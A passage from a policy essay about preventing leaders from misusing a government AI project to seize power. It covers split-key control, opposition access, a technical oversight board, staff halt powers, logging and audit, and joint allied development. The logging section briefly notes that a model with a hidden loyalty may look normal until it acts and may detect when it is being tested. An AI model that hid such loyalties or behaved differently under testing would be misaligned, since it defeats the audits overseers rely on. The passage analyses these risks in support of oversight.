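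If unlocking an AI system takes *k* of its *n* key holders, plotters need *k* of them, while any *n* − *k* + 1 can block its use. Suppose the holders are the president's office, the opposition, a court, the developer and an independent board. If unlocking takes three of the five, any three can also block it. Requiring four would make a coup harder, but any two holders could then block the system's use in responding to a cyberattack.

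Splitting the key protects a stored file much better than a running model. The chips need usable weights to run the model, so whoever controls the machines may be able to copy the weights or keep the model running. The arrangement also fails if the president can choose most of the key holders.

If opposition legislators and judges can use the same model as the government, they can check the government's claims and prepare for its tactics. They would also need enough computing power, because a government that can run a thousand times as many copies still has a large advantage. The executive should not be able to read their questions to the model.

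Access to information is of little use to people who cannot act on it. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration told a few congressional leaders of both parties about a secret warrantless surveillance programme. In 2003 one of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president that he could not properly evaluate the programme because he was unable to consult his staff or a lawyer. The programme continued after he sent the letter.

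*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an independent civilian board of technical experts for a US government AGI project. Congress would give the board binding authority over the training of larger models and their use inside the project. Before each major stage, the technical staff would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and the board could approve the stage only by a supermajority.

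Such a board could stop a reckless training run but would be much less useful against deliberate abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit it as far as possible to technical safety and leave the strategic use of models to others. The board might therefore approve a model that reliably compiled lists of the president's opponents. She places the concentration of power outside the paper's scope, but she recommends a plan for responding to a coup by people inside the project. The plan might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention, though the latter assumes that the army is not on the plotters' side.

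A president may also be able to dismiss the board's members. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is one of the paper's models. The commissioner said he had been given no cause.

Another part of the proposal would restore some of the human ability to refuse that AI might remove. Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Staff could also object anonymously through a representative. But the power to halt applies only to training, and a leader planning a coup would probably use a finished model.

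**Logging and outside audit.** A permanent record of who used the system, and for what, makes secret misuse riskier for the officials involved. The legislature or a court should hold a copy so that the executive cannot erase it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with the technical knowledge to examine the project. That official would also need protection from dismissal, since Trump removed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025. Logs reveal an abuse only after it has begun, and a model with a hidden loyalty may leave an ordinary record until it acts. Tests may also miss the loyalty, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

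Belfield would have the United States build frontier AI jointly with allied governments and private companies. He ranks this option as the least prone to misuse but also the least feasible. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries share the costs and get different levels of access. Secrecy would be harder to maintain if several parliaments had to approve the funding.

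The allies' influence would be weakest in an emergency. If the main data centres were in the United States, a president could shut the allies out. The allies could then stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines, but the data centres would keep running on the chips they already had.
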